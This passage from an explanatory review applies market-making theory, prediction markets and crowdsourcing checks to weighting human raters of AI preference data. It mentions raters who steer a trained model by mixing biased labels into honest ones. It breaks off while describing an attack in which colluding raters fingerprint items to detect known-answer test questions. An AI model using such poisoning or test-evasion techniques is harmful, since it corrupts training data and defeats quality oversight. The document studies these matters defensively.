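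The model assumes that some traders receive private news on a fraction α of days. Uninformed traders place an average of ε buy orders and ε sell orders every day. On a news day, informed traders add an average of μ orders, all of them purchases if the news is good and sales if it is bad. The informed share of all orders is then

PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

For example, suppose news arrives on 40% of days, informed traders place 100 orders on those days, and uninformed traders place 80 buy orders and 80 sell orders every day. PIN is then 40/(40 + 160), or 20%. A typical quiet day has 80 purchases and 80 sales, a good-news day has 180 purchases and 80 sales, and a bad-news day has the reverse. The researcher doesn't know which days had news, so a computer searches for the values of α, μ and ε that make the observed daily counts most probable, much as the Dawid-Skene model estimates raters' confusion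 matrices without the correct answers.

The 20% is an average across days without news, when no orders are informed, and days with news, when 38% are. Easley and his co-authors found that PIN was lower for stocks with high trading volume.

One-sided trading, which PIN treats as a sign of information, can have other causes. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes that traders often split a large order into many small ones, which makes even uninformed trading look one-sided over short periods. A pension fund that spends a day selling shares to pay its members can therefore look like many traders acting on bad news.

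The paper also describes a dispute over VPIN, a faster version of PIN that measures the imbalance between purchases and sales over successive blocks of trading volume. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN's forecasting power came largely from its correlation with trading intensity. VPIN's inventors reject that interpretation.

### Dealers that learn from trades alone

Researchers can estimate PIN after the fact, but a dealer has to set prices as orders arrive. *A learning market-maker in the Glosten-Milgrom model* (Das, 2005) turns the theory into a working algorithm for doing this. The simulated dealer keeps a probability for every possible value of a stock, in one-cent steps. After each order, it raises the probabilities of the values that make such an order more likely and lowers the others. It then sets the ask to the stock's expected value if the next order is a purchase, and the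 bid to its expected value if the next order is a sale.

In the simulations, the stock's value jumped about once in 1,000 time steps, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. The spread widened sharply after a jump and narrowed again quickly as the dealer learned the new value from orders. However, Das assumes the dealer already knows the share of informed traders and when each jump happens, though not its size or direction.

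ZeroSwap, an algorithm for cryptocurrency markets, manages without either. Nadkarni, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *ZeroSwap*, start from the observation that when the dealer's price is right, informed traders have no reason to trade and uninformed ones are equally likely to buy or sell. An excess of purchases therefore suggests that the price is too low. The algorithm learns by trial and error to move its prices so as to maximize

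−n² − c × (ask − bid)²

where n is the number of recent purchases minus the number of recent sales, and c is a constant. Without the second term, the dealer could keep purchases and sales balanced by setting such a wide spread that no informed trader would ever deal with it.

In simulations, ZeroSwap lost about 0.2% per trade. An earlier algorithm that received feedback based on the true price had comparable losses while charging a narrower spread. A dealer using Bayes' rule, who knew the informed share and how often the price moved, lost almost nothing. ZeroSwap performed well when the informed share kept changing, but its prices became less fair to traders when the true price moved in larger or more frequent jumps.

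These results depend on uninformed traders being as likely to buy as to sell. If an asset became fashionable and they all bought it at once, ZeroSwap would raise the price just as it would after good news.

### Testing the measures on disclosed trades

Measures of informed trading such as PIN and λ are hard to check because researchers seldom know which traders were informed. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) found an exception in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* In the United States, investors who acquired more than 5% of a company's shares and wanted to influence its management had to file a disclosure called Schedule 13D within ten days. The form lists their trades over the previous 60 days. These activist investors were informed when they made those trades because they knew their own plans.

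In the 2012 version of the study, Collin-Dufresne and Fos examined 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010. The average share price rose about 6% more than the market between ten days before a filing and one day after it, and the average investor made $1.13 million on a $30 million stake. The information was clearly valuable. Yet on the days when these investors traded, the standard measures suggested that there was less informed trading than usual:

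- Measured price impact was almost 30% below the sample average.
- Amihud's illiquidity measure, which compares price changes with the value of shares traded, fell by more than 45%.
- PIN also fell.

Share prices nevertheless rose more than the market on those days, so the purchases did affect prices. The measures failed to pick this up.

The 2015 version gives two explanations. The first is that activists choose to trade when the market is liquid, meaning that others are trading heavily and prices are hard to move. This fits Kyle's model, where λ is lowest when uninformed trading is highest. If uninformed trading varies from day to day, an informed trader who can wait will buy most on the days when price impact is low. *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016) extends Kyle's model to markets whose liquidity changes in this way.

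Second, activists use limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a stated price. When a seller accepts one, the seller has started the trade, so a measure based on who started each trade records a sale even though the informed party was buying.

Roşu's result is another reason not to rely on the spread. Even if uninformed trading never varied, the spread would return to its old level once the dealer had adjusted to a larger share of informed traders.

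The failure may be specific to patient traders. An activist can wait weeks for a good day to buy, but someone whose news will be public in a minute has to trade at once. Collin-Dufresne and Fos suggest that the measures may work better for such short-lived information.

### Mark-outs and known clients

In an anonymous market, dealers can at best learn how much information there is in the orders as a whole. Dealers who know their clients can also find out who has it, by recording what the price does after each client trades. This price change is called a mark-out. If m is the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, then

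mark-out = direction × (m after − m before) / (m before)

where direction is +1 for a purchase by the client and −1 for a sale. Suppose a client buys when the midpoint is $100.00, and ten seconds later it is $100.03. The mark-out is 0.03%, or 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A positive mark-out means that the price moved in the client's favour and against the dealer.

A dealer can learn very little from one mark-out because prices move all the time. If ten-second price changes have a standard deviation of 5 basis points, and a client's true average mark-out is 1 basis point, the dealer needs about 100 trades to reduce the standard error to 0.5 basis points.

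A client who happens to buy bonds just before the whole market rises will have good mark-outs without knowing anything special, so even a reliable average can mislead. *Quality-Adjusted Hit-Ratio Targeting in Corporate Bond Market Making* (2026) recommends subtracting the parts of each mark-out that come from market-wide movements, the bond's predictable return and other known influences, and treating only the remainder as evidence about the client. A fund that buys bonds with attractive predictable returns may cost the dealer money, but in that case the dealer's mistake was to underprice those returns.

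The price from which a mark-out is measured also matters. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* points out that if nobody can predict where the reference price will go next, a trade's mark-out is as likely to be good as bad, whatever share of traders is informed. The dealer's loss then comes from the gap between its outdated quote and the reference price at the time of the trade, so the dealer has to measure that gap instead.

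### Whether good mark-outs last

If mark-outs identify informed traders, the traders with the best mark-outs in one period should also do well in the next. *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026) tested this on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes every order with the account, or wallet, that placed it. The data include 14.3 million orders from 147,113 wallets in July 2026. Zhai took the 2,314 wallets with at least 100 qualifying orders from July 1 to July 10 and calculated each one's average ten-second mark-out over those days, giving larger orders more weight, then did the same for the next ten days.

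The rank correlation between the two periods was 0.52. Sampling error would have limited the correlation to about 0.65 to 0.68 even if each wallet's true average had never changed, so most of the difference between wallets lasted. After adjustments for order size, market conditions and similar factors, later mark-outs were roughly flat across the bottom three quarters of wallets and rose to 3.11 basis points in the top 5%. The wallets with the worst early scores moved back towards zero, which suggests that many of them had been unlucky.

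Large orders can push a price temporarily, which would give a trader a good mark-out even without information. Zhai found that the top wallets' average mark-out grew from 1.25 basis points after half a second to 2.11 after ten seconds and remained high after five minutes, by which time a temporary push would have faded. Some wallets may still score well because a series of orders in the same direction keeps moving the price. Subtracting the average mark-out of other wallets trading the same asset in the same minute didn't change the main results.

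Knowing who was trading also improved forecasts. A model that used only anonymous prices and orders explained 10.88% of the variation in price changes over the next second. Adding the current activity of the top 10% of wallets raised this to 12.31%, a small improvement in absolute terms. Zhai repeated the exercise with 200 groups of other wallets that traded about as much, and none produced as large a gain. The test shows that some accounts consistently trade just before favourable price moves, but not whether they have private information, faster computers or better forecasts.

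### Predicting which trades will be harmful

A client's average doesn't show which of their trades the dealer should worry about. In *Detecting Toxic Flow*, Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023) predict whether each trade will be toxic, meaning that the client could reverse it at a profit within a set time. Their data cover 462,023 euro-dollar trades made by six clients of the broker LMAX in 2022.

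| | Toxic within 1 second | Within 10 seconds | Within 70 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 2 | 7.0% | 42.4% | 74.9% |
| Client 4 | 3.4% | 30.7% | 66.0% |
| All six clients | 6.6% | 38.2% | 71.0% |

The percentages of toxic trades rise with time even for clients who know nothing, because a price that moves at random will eventually move far enough in the client's favour to make almost any trade toxic. Cartea and colleagues therefore distinguish "toxic" from "informed" trades.

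A neural network trained on 183 facts about each trade, including the state of the market, the client's recent activity and the share of the client's earlier trades that had been toxic, predicted toxic trades better than three alternatives at every time horizon. It updated itself as the outcome of each trade became known. The simplest alternative, a running average of how often trades had been toxic, did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against the average, because it gave nearly the same prediction for every trade and so could hardly rank them.

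When Cartea and colleagues removed the information about individual clients, the network's predictions became substantially worse. But training a separate model for each client gave worse results than training one model on all of them, because some clients had too few trades to learn from. The best approach was to train one model on all clients and include each client's record as one of the inputs.

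The broker can use the prediction to decide whether to keep a trade on its own books or pass the risk on by making a matching trade elsewhere. If it earns half the spread on each trade it keeps, and loses an amount L when the trade is toxic, it should keep the trade when

probability of toxicity < (half the spread) / L

If half the spread is $10 and a toxic trade costs $40, the broker should pass a trade on to the market when it has more than a 25% chance of being toxic. This rule leaves out the risk of holding a large position. On the LMAX data, following the network's predictions earned more than following any of the alternatives, assuming that passing trades on doesn't move the market price.

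*Unwinding Toxic Flow with Partial Information* (2024) models a trading desk that can't observe how toxic its clients' orders are and has to keep revising its estimate. In the model, passing trades on affects the orders that the desk receives later, and even a weak effect made a marked difference to profits. *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow* (2025) derives rules for when a broker should keep trades and when it should pass them on. The broker can fit these rules directly to its data, without first estimating how the market works.

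Dealers can also charge clients different prices. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) models a dealer who sorts clients into tiers and sets quotes according to how informed each tier tends to be. The dealer also learns from the prices clients accept. If a client in an informed tier buys at a price that looks far too high, the dealer should suspect that the client knows something and raise its estimate of the value.

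Clients can also learn from the dealer's quotes. A dealer that has bought too much of an asset usually lowers its prices to attract buyers, and some clients watch for this and trade on the price movement they expect next. Barzykin and colleagues therefore account for this information leak, as well as the losses to informed clients, when calculating the best quotes.

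## What the market maker's method offers for weighting raters

A market maker watching orders and a developer reading labels both have to decide how much to change their beliefs based on one stranger's action, and they can use the same formula. But only part of the market maker's method applies to raters, because market makers soon learn roughly who was right and their customers have money at stake.

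### The same update

In the Glosten-Milgrom model, a purchase multiplies the odds that the asset's value is high by (1 + s)/(1 − s), where s is the share of informed traders. A label from a rater of accuracy p multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). The two multipliers are equal when

p = (1 + s)/2

An order from a pool in which 20% of traders are informed moves beliefs as far as a label from a rater who is right 60% of the time. The logarithm of the multiplier is the rater's weight in the optimal vote, and s plays the same role as b in the agreement formula. The Glosten-Milgrom model describes traders, not raters, so this comparison is an inference from the two formulas.

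The match holds for a single label. With several labels, a developer can do better than a dealer in an anonymous market, because the developer knows which rater gave each label and can weight each one separately.

### Protection without identifying anyone

A dealer can cover its losses to informed traders by charging everyone a spread, which it widens when more of its customers are informed. A developer can also protect itself without identifying anyone, but the danger it faces is uninformed raters, so it has to be more cautious when fewer of its raters are informed.

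A cautious developer can make smaller updates. If 20% of raters are informed, one label for response A justifies only a 60% probability that A is better, so the developer can train the reward model towards 60% instead of 100%. The developer can also keep buying labels until one response is far enough ahead. The table shows what this takes on clear-cut items, assuming that raters err independently and that both responses are equally likely to be better beforehand.

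| Informed share | How often two raters agree | Probability justified by one label | Lead needed for 95% confidence | Average labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 60% | 8 votes | 37 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 3 votes | 5.6 |
| 80% | 82% | 90% | 2 votes | 2.4 |

The developer can estimate the informed share, s, from the agreement rate, which is (1 + s²)/2 for two raters drawn at random from a large pool. However, a low agreement rate can also mean that the responses are nearly equal in quality.

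The big drawback of this protection is that it gives the best rater the same weight as everyone else. At 37 labels per item, finding the informed raters usually works better. The pool average is most useful for newcomers, whose own records are too short to score. A developer can start them at the pool's weight and move towards an individual estimate as their labels accumulate.

### What dealers have that developers lack

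The largest difference is that a dealer can calculate a mark-out seconds after a trade, without asking anyone's opinion. A developer who has only labels must compare raters with one another, which takes many more labels than grading against an answer key and can't reveal mistakes that all the raters share.

Traders also risk their own money, so what the uninformed ones lose covers the dealer's losses to the informed. Nadkarni and colleagues describe the dealer's losses as payment for the informed traders' information. A rater paid per label earns the same amount whether they know the answer or guess, so the developer pays for the uninformed labels and is also harmed by them.

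Because trading is voluntary, a decision not to trade can be informative. In Nadkarni and colleagues' model, only informed traders ever decline to trade, and they do so when the true price lies between the bid and the ask. The dealer can therefore infer from a visit without a trade that its prices are about right. Traders can also show confidence by buying more. Raters who must answer every item can do neither. A developer could let them skip items, but raters who don't know the answer will guess if skipping is unpaid, and lazy raters will skip if it is paid. A "much better" button captures some confidence, but raters risk nothing by pressing it.

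The informed trader in Kyle's model hides by keeping orders small enough to pass for ordinary trading, whereas a rater paid for quality wants the developer to notice their expertise. The developer can therefore ask for credentials and explanations that a trader would not volunteer, but uninformed raters then have a reason to look informed. A rater who wants to steer the trained model still has a reason to hide, and can do so by mixing a few biased labels into many honest ones.

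### Wealth as weight

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. Traders who are often right become richer and can place larger bets, so no one has to decide whose opinion counts most.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out this process for traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the price is m, a trader who believes the probability is p, and that p is higher than m, stakes this fraction of their wealth:

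(p − m) / (1 − m)

The market price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one believes an event has probability 0.8 and the other 0.4. The price is 0.6. The optimist stakes half their money, $25, on the event, and the pessimist stakes a third, $16.67, against it. If the event happens, the optimist ends up with $66.67 and the pessimist with $33.33, so their shares of the wealth are 2/3 and 1/3. If it doesn't, the shares are 1/4 and 3/4.

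Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. If the two traders are equally likely to be right at the start, then after the event happens, the probability that the optimist is right is 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or 2/3. The price for the next such event would be 0.67, although neither trader has changed their mind.

A developer could run this calculation with imaginary money. Each rater would start with the same bankroll and report a probability that response A is better, and the developer would place the Kelly bets on their behalf. A plain click can't count as 100% certainty, because a Kelly bettor who is certain stakes everything and loses it all with one mistake. Bettors with less extreme beliefs risk ruin too. In tests of betting strategies for forecasting models, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found that returns from Kelly betting varied especially widely and that the strategy left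 many models with nothing.

A common precaution is to stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to moving one's belief partway towards the market price. When they simulated 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price depended more on recent outcomes. This dependence on recent outcomes would suit raters whose reliability changes, but the price also kept fluctuating when the event's true probability was constant.

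Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a bound on the market's log loss that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. Log loss is the sum of −log(q) over all questions, where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. The market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most log(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of wealth. For 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the bound is 4.6, however many questions there are.

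But the guarantee compares the market with the best individual rater, and a developer can often do better by combining raters. Suppose two raters with independent evidence each report an 80% probability for A, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The wealth-weighted average is 80%. Bayes' rule multiplies their odds, 4:1 each, to get 16:1, or about 94%. Wealth is therefore a good way to find out whom to trust, but the optimal vote makes better use of several independent raters.

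### Judging raters by a later consensus

In that model, wealth changes hands only when an outcome is known. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, extends the model to forecasts that change over time and values each bettor's position at the current consensus before the outcome is known.

In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice start with $50 each and forecast a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance and Alice gives it 50%, so they bet at 65%. After the first quarter, Bob lowers his forecast to 50%, which brings the consensus to 50%. At that price, Bob's position is worth about $45 and Alice's $55. By the last quarter they agree on 80%, and their bets cancel out. Bob has lost about $9 to Alice, whichever team wins.

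This is close to a mark-out without ground truth. A developer could ask raters for a probability, show them new evidence such as a specialist's note, and ask again. Raters whose first answers anticipated the later consensus would gain weight. Applying Beuoy's method to raters this way is an untested inference, and it depends on the later consensus being better informed than the earlier one. If the specialist's note is wrong, the method gives more weight to raters who had already made the same mistake. A rater with a large share of the wealth also pulls the consensus towards their own view, so their score depends partly on their own answers.

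### Market scoring rules and online learning

Prediction markets with few traders often use a market scoring rule. The market displays a current probability, which anyone can change, and pays each trader for improving it. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who changes the probability of what later happens from q to q′ receives

c × log(q′/q)

where c sets the size of the payments. With c = $100, raising the probability from 50% to 80% earns $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it doesn't. The sponsor covers the difference between what traders win and lose. For a question with two outcomes that starts at 50%, this costs at most $69, however many people trade.

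Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, prove that these markets correspond to a family of online-learning algorithms, which make repeated decisions by weighting a group of experts according to their past losses. The logarithmic rule corresponds to an algorithm called Weighted Majority, in which each expert's weight is proportional to

exp(−rate × total loss so far)

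In this correspondence, the "experts" are the possible outcomes of an event, not the traders, and the weights are the outcomes' prices. The theorem therefore doesn't describe how a market weights its participants. A developer can instead treat raters as the experts and use the algorithm directly, without a market. With a learning rate of 0.1, two raters with 10 and 20 mistakes get weights of 73% and 27%.

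The guarantee is useful over long periods. With 100 raters and 10,000 items, a developer who follows one rater at a time, drawn at random according to the weights, can expect at most about 430 more mistakes than the best rater, or 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. But this method also needs outcomes, because mistakes can't be counted without them.

### Markets that settle without an outcome

A self-resolving market pays traders according to something inside the market, instead of an external event. The simplest version uses the final price. The risk is that traders will guess what other traders will say, whether or not it is true.

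Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version that gives people a reason to be honest. It works as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier predictions and report a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k participants receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid for moving the forecast closer to the final participant's prediction.

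If someone changes the forecast from q to q′ and the final prediction is r, the payment is proportional to

r log(q′/q) + (1 − r) log((1 − q′)/(1 − q))

Raising a forecast from 50% to 70% scores 0.25 if the final prediction is 90%, and −0.26 if it is 30%. Leaving the forecast unchanged scores zero, so people who all repeat the same number earn nothing from the scored part.

The final participant's prediction is used in place of the truth because that participant has seen everyone else's predictions. The gap of k people prevents earlier participants from steering the final prediction, since later independent information outweighs any one person's influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough k, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by misreporting if everyone else is honest.

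The formula gives a k of 6 when each participant receives one of two possible clues, which points to the right answer 75% of the time. If clues can differ in strength, so that neighbouring ones are only half as far apart, and nothing else changes, k rises to about 15. When clues are right 60% of the time, the same change raises k from 6 to about 74. Preference datasets often have three to five labels per item, so a developer could afford such a market only for selected items.

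The proof also relies on assumptions that may fail for raters:

- **Everyone is informed.** Each participant's information must meet a minimum standard, which rules out pure guessers. The mechanism therefore assumes away much of the problem that a developer wants to solve. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several final predictions if some participants may be uninformed.
- **Information is independent once the truth is fixed.** The shared working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could break this condition, as could a common misconception.
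- **Everyone starts from the same beliefs and updates by Bayes' rule.** *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers differing starting beliefs a problem for the design, and also points out that the last trader is extremely powerful. If one rater in ten wants a particular answer to win, there is a 10% chance that such a rater comes last and determines everyone else's pay for that item.

Honesty is one equilibrium, but another is for all participants to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Agreement rates have the same ambiguity of sign. Showing raters the earlier predictions also makes their reports unsuitable for the Dawid-Skene model, which needs independent labels.

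*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that "market" is the wrong word for this design and calls it a sequential form of peer prediction, which scores raters against one another's reports. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a peer prediction method for scoring rankings, with uses such as human feedback on language models. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) ties some payments to how much each person has staked. It rewards people for agreeing with the group's final answer and penalizes them for disagreeing, so here too agreement is rewarded even when the group is wrong.

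### Experiments with self-resolving markets

The available experiments test the simpler design that settles on the closing price. In *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018), six people estimated the share of black balls in a virtual urn from random draws. In each of ten rounds, three traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one that closed at an unpredictable time.

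The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from one round in which the ordinary market was very inaccurate. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. A follow-up experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, also found that the two types were practically equivalent in accuracy.

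These results suggest that people don't automatically stop trying to answer the question when only the closing price matters. One participant in the 2018 experiment saw no alternative to using the draws and assuming that others did the same. But random draws from an urn are informative and independent by construction, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when people share a misconception. It also didn't test manipulation, and its instructions described the closing price as the market's judgment of the true probability, which may have encouraged honest trading. Srinivasan and colleagues say their own design could be used to collect data for machine learning, and call empirical tests the most important next step.

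### Using delayed outcomes

Without outcomes, a developer can still adopt the dealer's caution towards the pool as a whole. Kelly bankrolls and Weighted Majority become practical once some labels can be checked against outcomes, even weeks later. For example, a program that a rater preferred may fail in use, or a specialist may later review a medical answer. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, update raters' weights using the preferences that customers reveal after the model's release, though they tested this method only on synthetic data.

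Outcomes for a small share of items may be enough to identify guessers. Suppose the developer treats every label as a 75% probability and runs the Kelly calculation for an informed rater who is right 75% of the time and one who guesses. On average, the informed rater's bankroll grows to 100 times the guesser's after about 17 outcomes. If 2% of items produce an outcome, each rater would need to label about 850 items, which is realistic for people who work on a project for weeks.

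Developers can also create outcomes to check ratings against. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets in which participants submit the evidence that settles a question, and its main example is evaluating language models. Traders could bet on which model is better and submit test questions that help decide the winner. By analogy, a rater who thinks a program is faulty could supply an input that makes it fail, so the developer can check the claim without knowing anything about the rater.

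Outcomes are easier to obtain for code, which can be run against tests, than for qualities such as a comforting tone. An outcome also has to be more reliable than the labels it is used to grade. If the outcome is which answer customers prefer, and most of them share a misconception about a drug dose, their choices will reduce the weight given to a nurse who got the dose right.

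## Buying extra evidence with audits, known-answer questions and repeated items

When outcomes arrive late or never, a developer can buy other evidence about its raters. It can audit some of their labels by paying an expert to recheck them. It can also show raters some items twice to see whether they give the same answer, and mix in known-answer questions, whose correct answers it already has. These checks differ in what they detect, what they cost and how many items they need, and they work less well once raters adapt to them.

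### Expert audits

In an audit, an expert labels a random sample of the items a rater has already done, and the developer counts how often the two agree. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues work out what this count reveals about η, the share of items that the rater judges carefully instead of flipping a coin. Suppose a share q of the population prefers response A, and the expert picks A with probability e. Define

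c = 4(q − ½)(e − ½)

and let c̄ be the average of c over the audited items. The chance that the rater and the expert agree is then

(1 + c̄η)/2

If everyone, including the expert, prefers the same response, c is 1. If q and e are both 90%, c is 0.64, and a guesser agrees with the expert 50% of the time and a fully careful rater 82%. If q and e are both 60%, as on a close call, c is only 0.04, and the fully careful rater agrees with the expert just 52% of the time, compared with 50% for the guesser.

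The error in the estimate of η is proportional to 1/(c̄√n), where n is the number of audited labels, so halving c̄ quadruples the number needed for the same error. For a rater who is careful on 80% of items, estimating that percentage with a standard error of ten percentage points takes about 180 audited labels if q and e are both 90%, and about 62,000 if both are 60%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated how many audited labels any method would need to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful on, say, 80% of items. They made the task easier by assuming the auditor knows q for every pair. Even so, reducing errors to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 labels per rater on three public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs are clear-cut. These figures depend on estimates of q from reward models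 or existing quality scores. They are also lower bounds, and a real auditor, who doesn't know q, would probably need more labels. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit could mean rechecking up to half of them.

The developer also has to know c̄. An agreement rate of 75% could come from a fully careful rater if c̄ is 0.5, or from one who is careful on 78% of items if c̄ is 0.64. The developer can estimate c̄ by auditing a few raters who are known to be careful.

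Audits can detect ignorance as well as carelessness, provided the expert knows more than the rater. But raters also score worse on audits when their tastes differ from the expert's.

### Repeated items

A developer can avoid the expert's fee, and the expert's taste, by comparing raters with themselves. Some items appear twice in a rater's queue, and the developer counts how often the two answers match. Let δ/2 be the chance that a rater who judges an item carefully gives a different answer the second time. Liu, Wang and colleagues then put the probability of a match at

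½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.02, a rater who is careful on 80% of items gives matching answers 89% of the time, one who is careful on 20% does so 60% of the time, and one who always guesses does so 50% of the time.

This is the audit formula with 1 − δ in place of c̄, so the developer learns more from a repeated item than from an audited one whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. With δ = 0.02, estimating η with a standard error of ten points takes about 40 repeats, compared with 180 audits on pairs that 90% of people judge the same way. In simulations, repeated items often led to fewer mistakes about raters than the theoretical minimum for audits. The advantage was greatest on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has many close calls.

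However, the simulations generated the repeat answers from the formula, using values of δ that Liu, Wang and colleagues chose. Real raters may be much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants' repeat answers matched 68% of the time. If those participants were careful throughout, 1 − δ was 0.36, and estimating η would take about 710 repeats. Their slight preferences were the least stable, so close calls can weaken this check too. The formula doesn't account for this, because it uses the same δ for every pair.

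The formula also assumes that a rater who was careful with an item the first time is careful with it again. If the rater's care the second time is independent of the first, both answers are careful only η² of the time, and η² replaces η in the formula. The rater who is careful on 80% of items then gives matching answers on 81% of repeated items instead of 89%. A developer who used the original formula would conclude that this rater was careful on only 64% of items.

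The main limit of repeated items is that they detect carelessness but not ignorance. A rater who wrongly believes that a drug dose is safe will pick the same dangerous answer both times and get a perfect consistency score. So will one who always picks the longer response without reading either. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response will also pass, unless the developer swaps the two responses on the second showing. The developer also needs to leave enough time between showings, because a guesser can remember a recent answer and repeat it.

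### Known-answer questions

Auditing a random sample of items is expensive because the sample includes close calls. The developer can instead choose questions on which every careful rater should agree. On these questions c is close to 1, and about 36 of them measure η as precisely as 180 audited labels on the 90% pairs.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose using a reward model to find these items. The reward model estimates the probability P that the first response is better, and the developer calculates

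certainty = 2 × |P − ½|

for every pair. The pairs with the highest certainty become known-answer questions, with the reward model's choice as the answer, and experts can screen them before use. Because the questions come from the dataset itself, they look like ordinary work. On most of the six preference datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues tested, the reward model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of its most certain tenth of pairs.

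That still leaves some wrong reference answers. If 5% of them are wrong at random, a perfect rater scores 95%, and the developer needs about 59 questions instead of 36. Patterned mistakes are more harmful. A reward model learns from raters, so it can assign high confidence to a misconception that most of them share. Raters who know better would then lose points on a test built from the model's choices.

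Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their questions with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each rater chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were tests. For 45 raters, the tests were ordinary-looking pairs on which the reward model was almost certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. Every rater was promised a bonus, worth half their base pay, for passing. The table shows the raters' accuracy on the other seven pairs.

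| Type of test | Raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking known-answer questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the raters somewhat better, which makes sense because a rater can follow an instruction without comparing the responses. But their advantage was only about four points, or less than a third of one item per rater, and with 45 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. The experiment also didn't measure whether the tests made raters more careful.

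### Whether easy questions reveal expertise on hard ones

The other seven pairs in the Prolific experiment were also clear-cut, since a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90% on each. The experiment therefore shows that raters who do well on some easy questions tend to do well on others. That would be enough if η were the same for every item, but two equally careful raters can differ greatly in what they know.

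Easy questions reveal little about differences in raters' ability. In the difficulty model of Whitehill and colleagues, a rater's accuracy depends on their ability multiplied by the clarity of the item. Suppose two raters have abilities of 2 and 4. On a very clear item, with a clarity of 3, the weaker rater is right 99.8% of the time and the stronger one practically always. On a hard item, with a clarity of 0.25, they are right 62% and 73% of the time. A short easy test would pass both, because the weaker rater makes only about one mistake in 400 easy questions. Asking each rater about 150 hard questions would separate their scores by about two standard errors.

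Choosing test questions by the reward model's certainty makes this worse, because it picks the pairs on which the developer needs raters least. If the reward model cannot predict with confidence which of two medical answers is safer, that pair is never used to test raters.

To find out who has expertise, a developer needs hard questions whose answers it has established some other way, such as by running code, waiting for an outcome or paying several specialists and checking that they agree. These questions cost more, but the developer can reuse them. Each subject needs its own set.

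### How many known-answer questions to use

Every known-answer question takes up time in which the rater could have labelled something new. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, find the best balance for raters who estimate quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each rater has a constant bias, and the developer uses k known-answer questions to measure and remove it. If r raters answer each ordinary item and σ² is the variance of their random errors, the average squared error of the combined estimates is

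(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

Increasing k from 1 to 10 cuts the term in brackets from 2 to 1.1, but increasing it from 10 to 100 cuts the term only to 1.01, while r keeps falling because raters have less time for ordinary items. The best k is roughly the square root of the number of items each rater answers, or about 30 if each answers 1,000. If raters also differ in how noisy they are, the best k is up to 1.7 times as large.

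The developer needs even fewer known-answer questions if it also scores raters on their agreement with one another. The best number per rater, k, is then about ℓ/√N, where ℓ is the number of items per rater and N is the number of ordinary items in the job. With 1,000 items per rater and 10,000 ordinary items, k is about 10. This saving depends on an accurate model of raters' errors, so it could disappear if many raters copy the same source.

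These rules come from numerical estimates, and preference labels may behave differently. The rules also aim to minimize error in the combined answers, not to judge individuals fairly. Thirty questions would measure η with a standard error of about 11 points, which may be precise enough for setting someone's weight but is a poor basis for dismissing them.

### When raters find the test questions

Known-answer questions work only if raters can't tell them from ordinary items. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, designed an attack that identifies them by how often they appear. An ordinary item goes to a few raters, but a question from a small test pool goes to many. The attack works as follows:

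1. Each colluding rater installs a browser plug-in that turns every item on the page into a short digital fingerprint.
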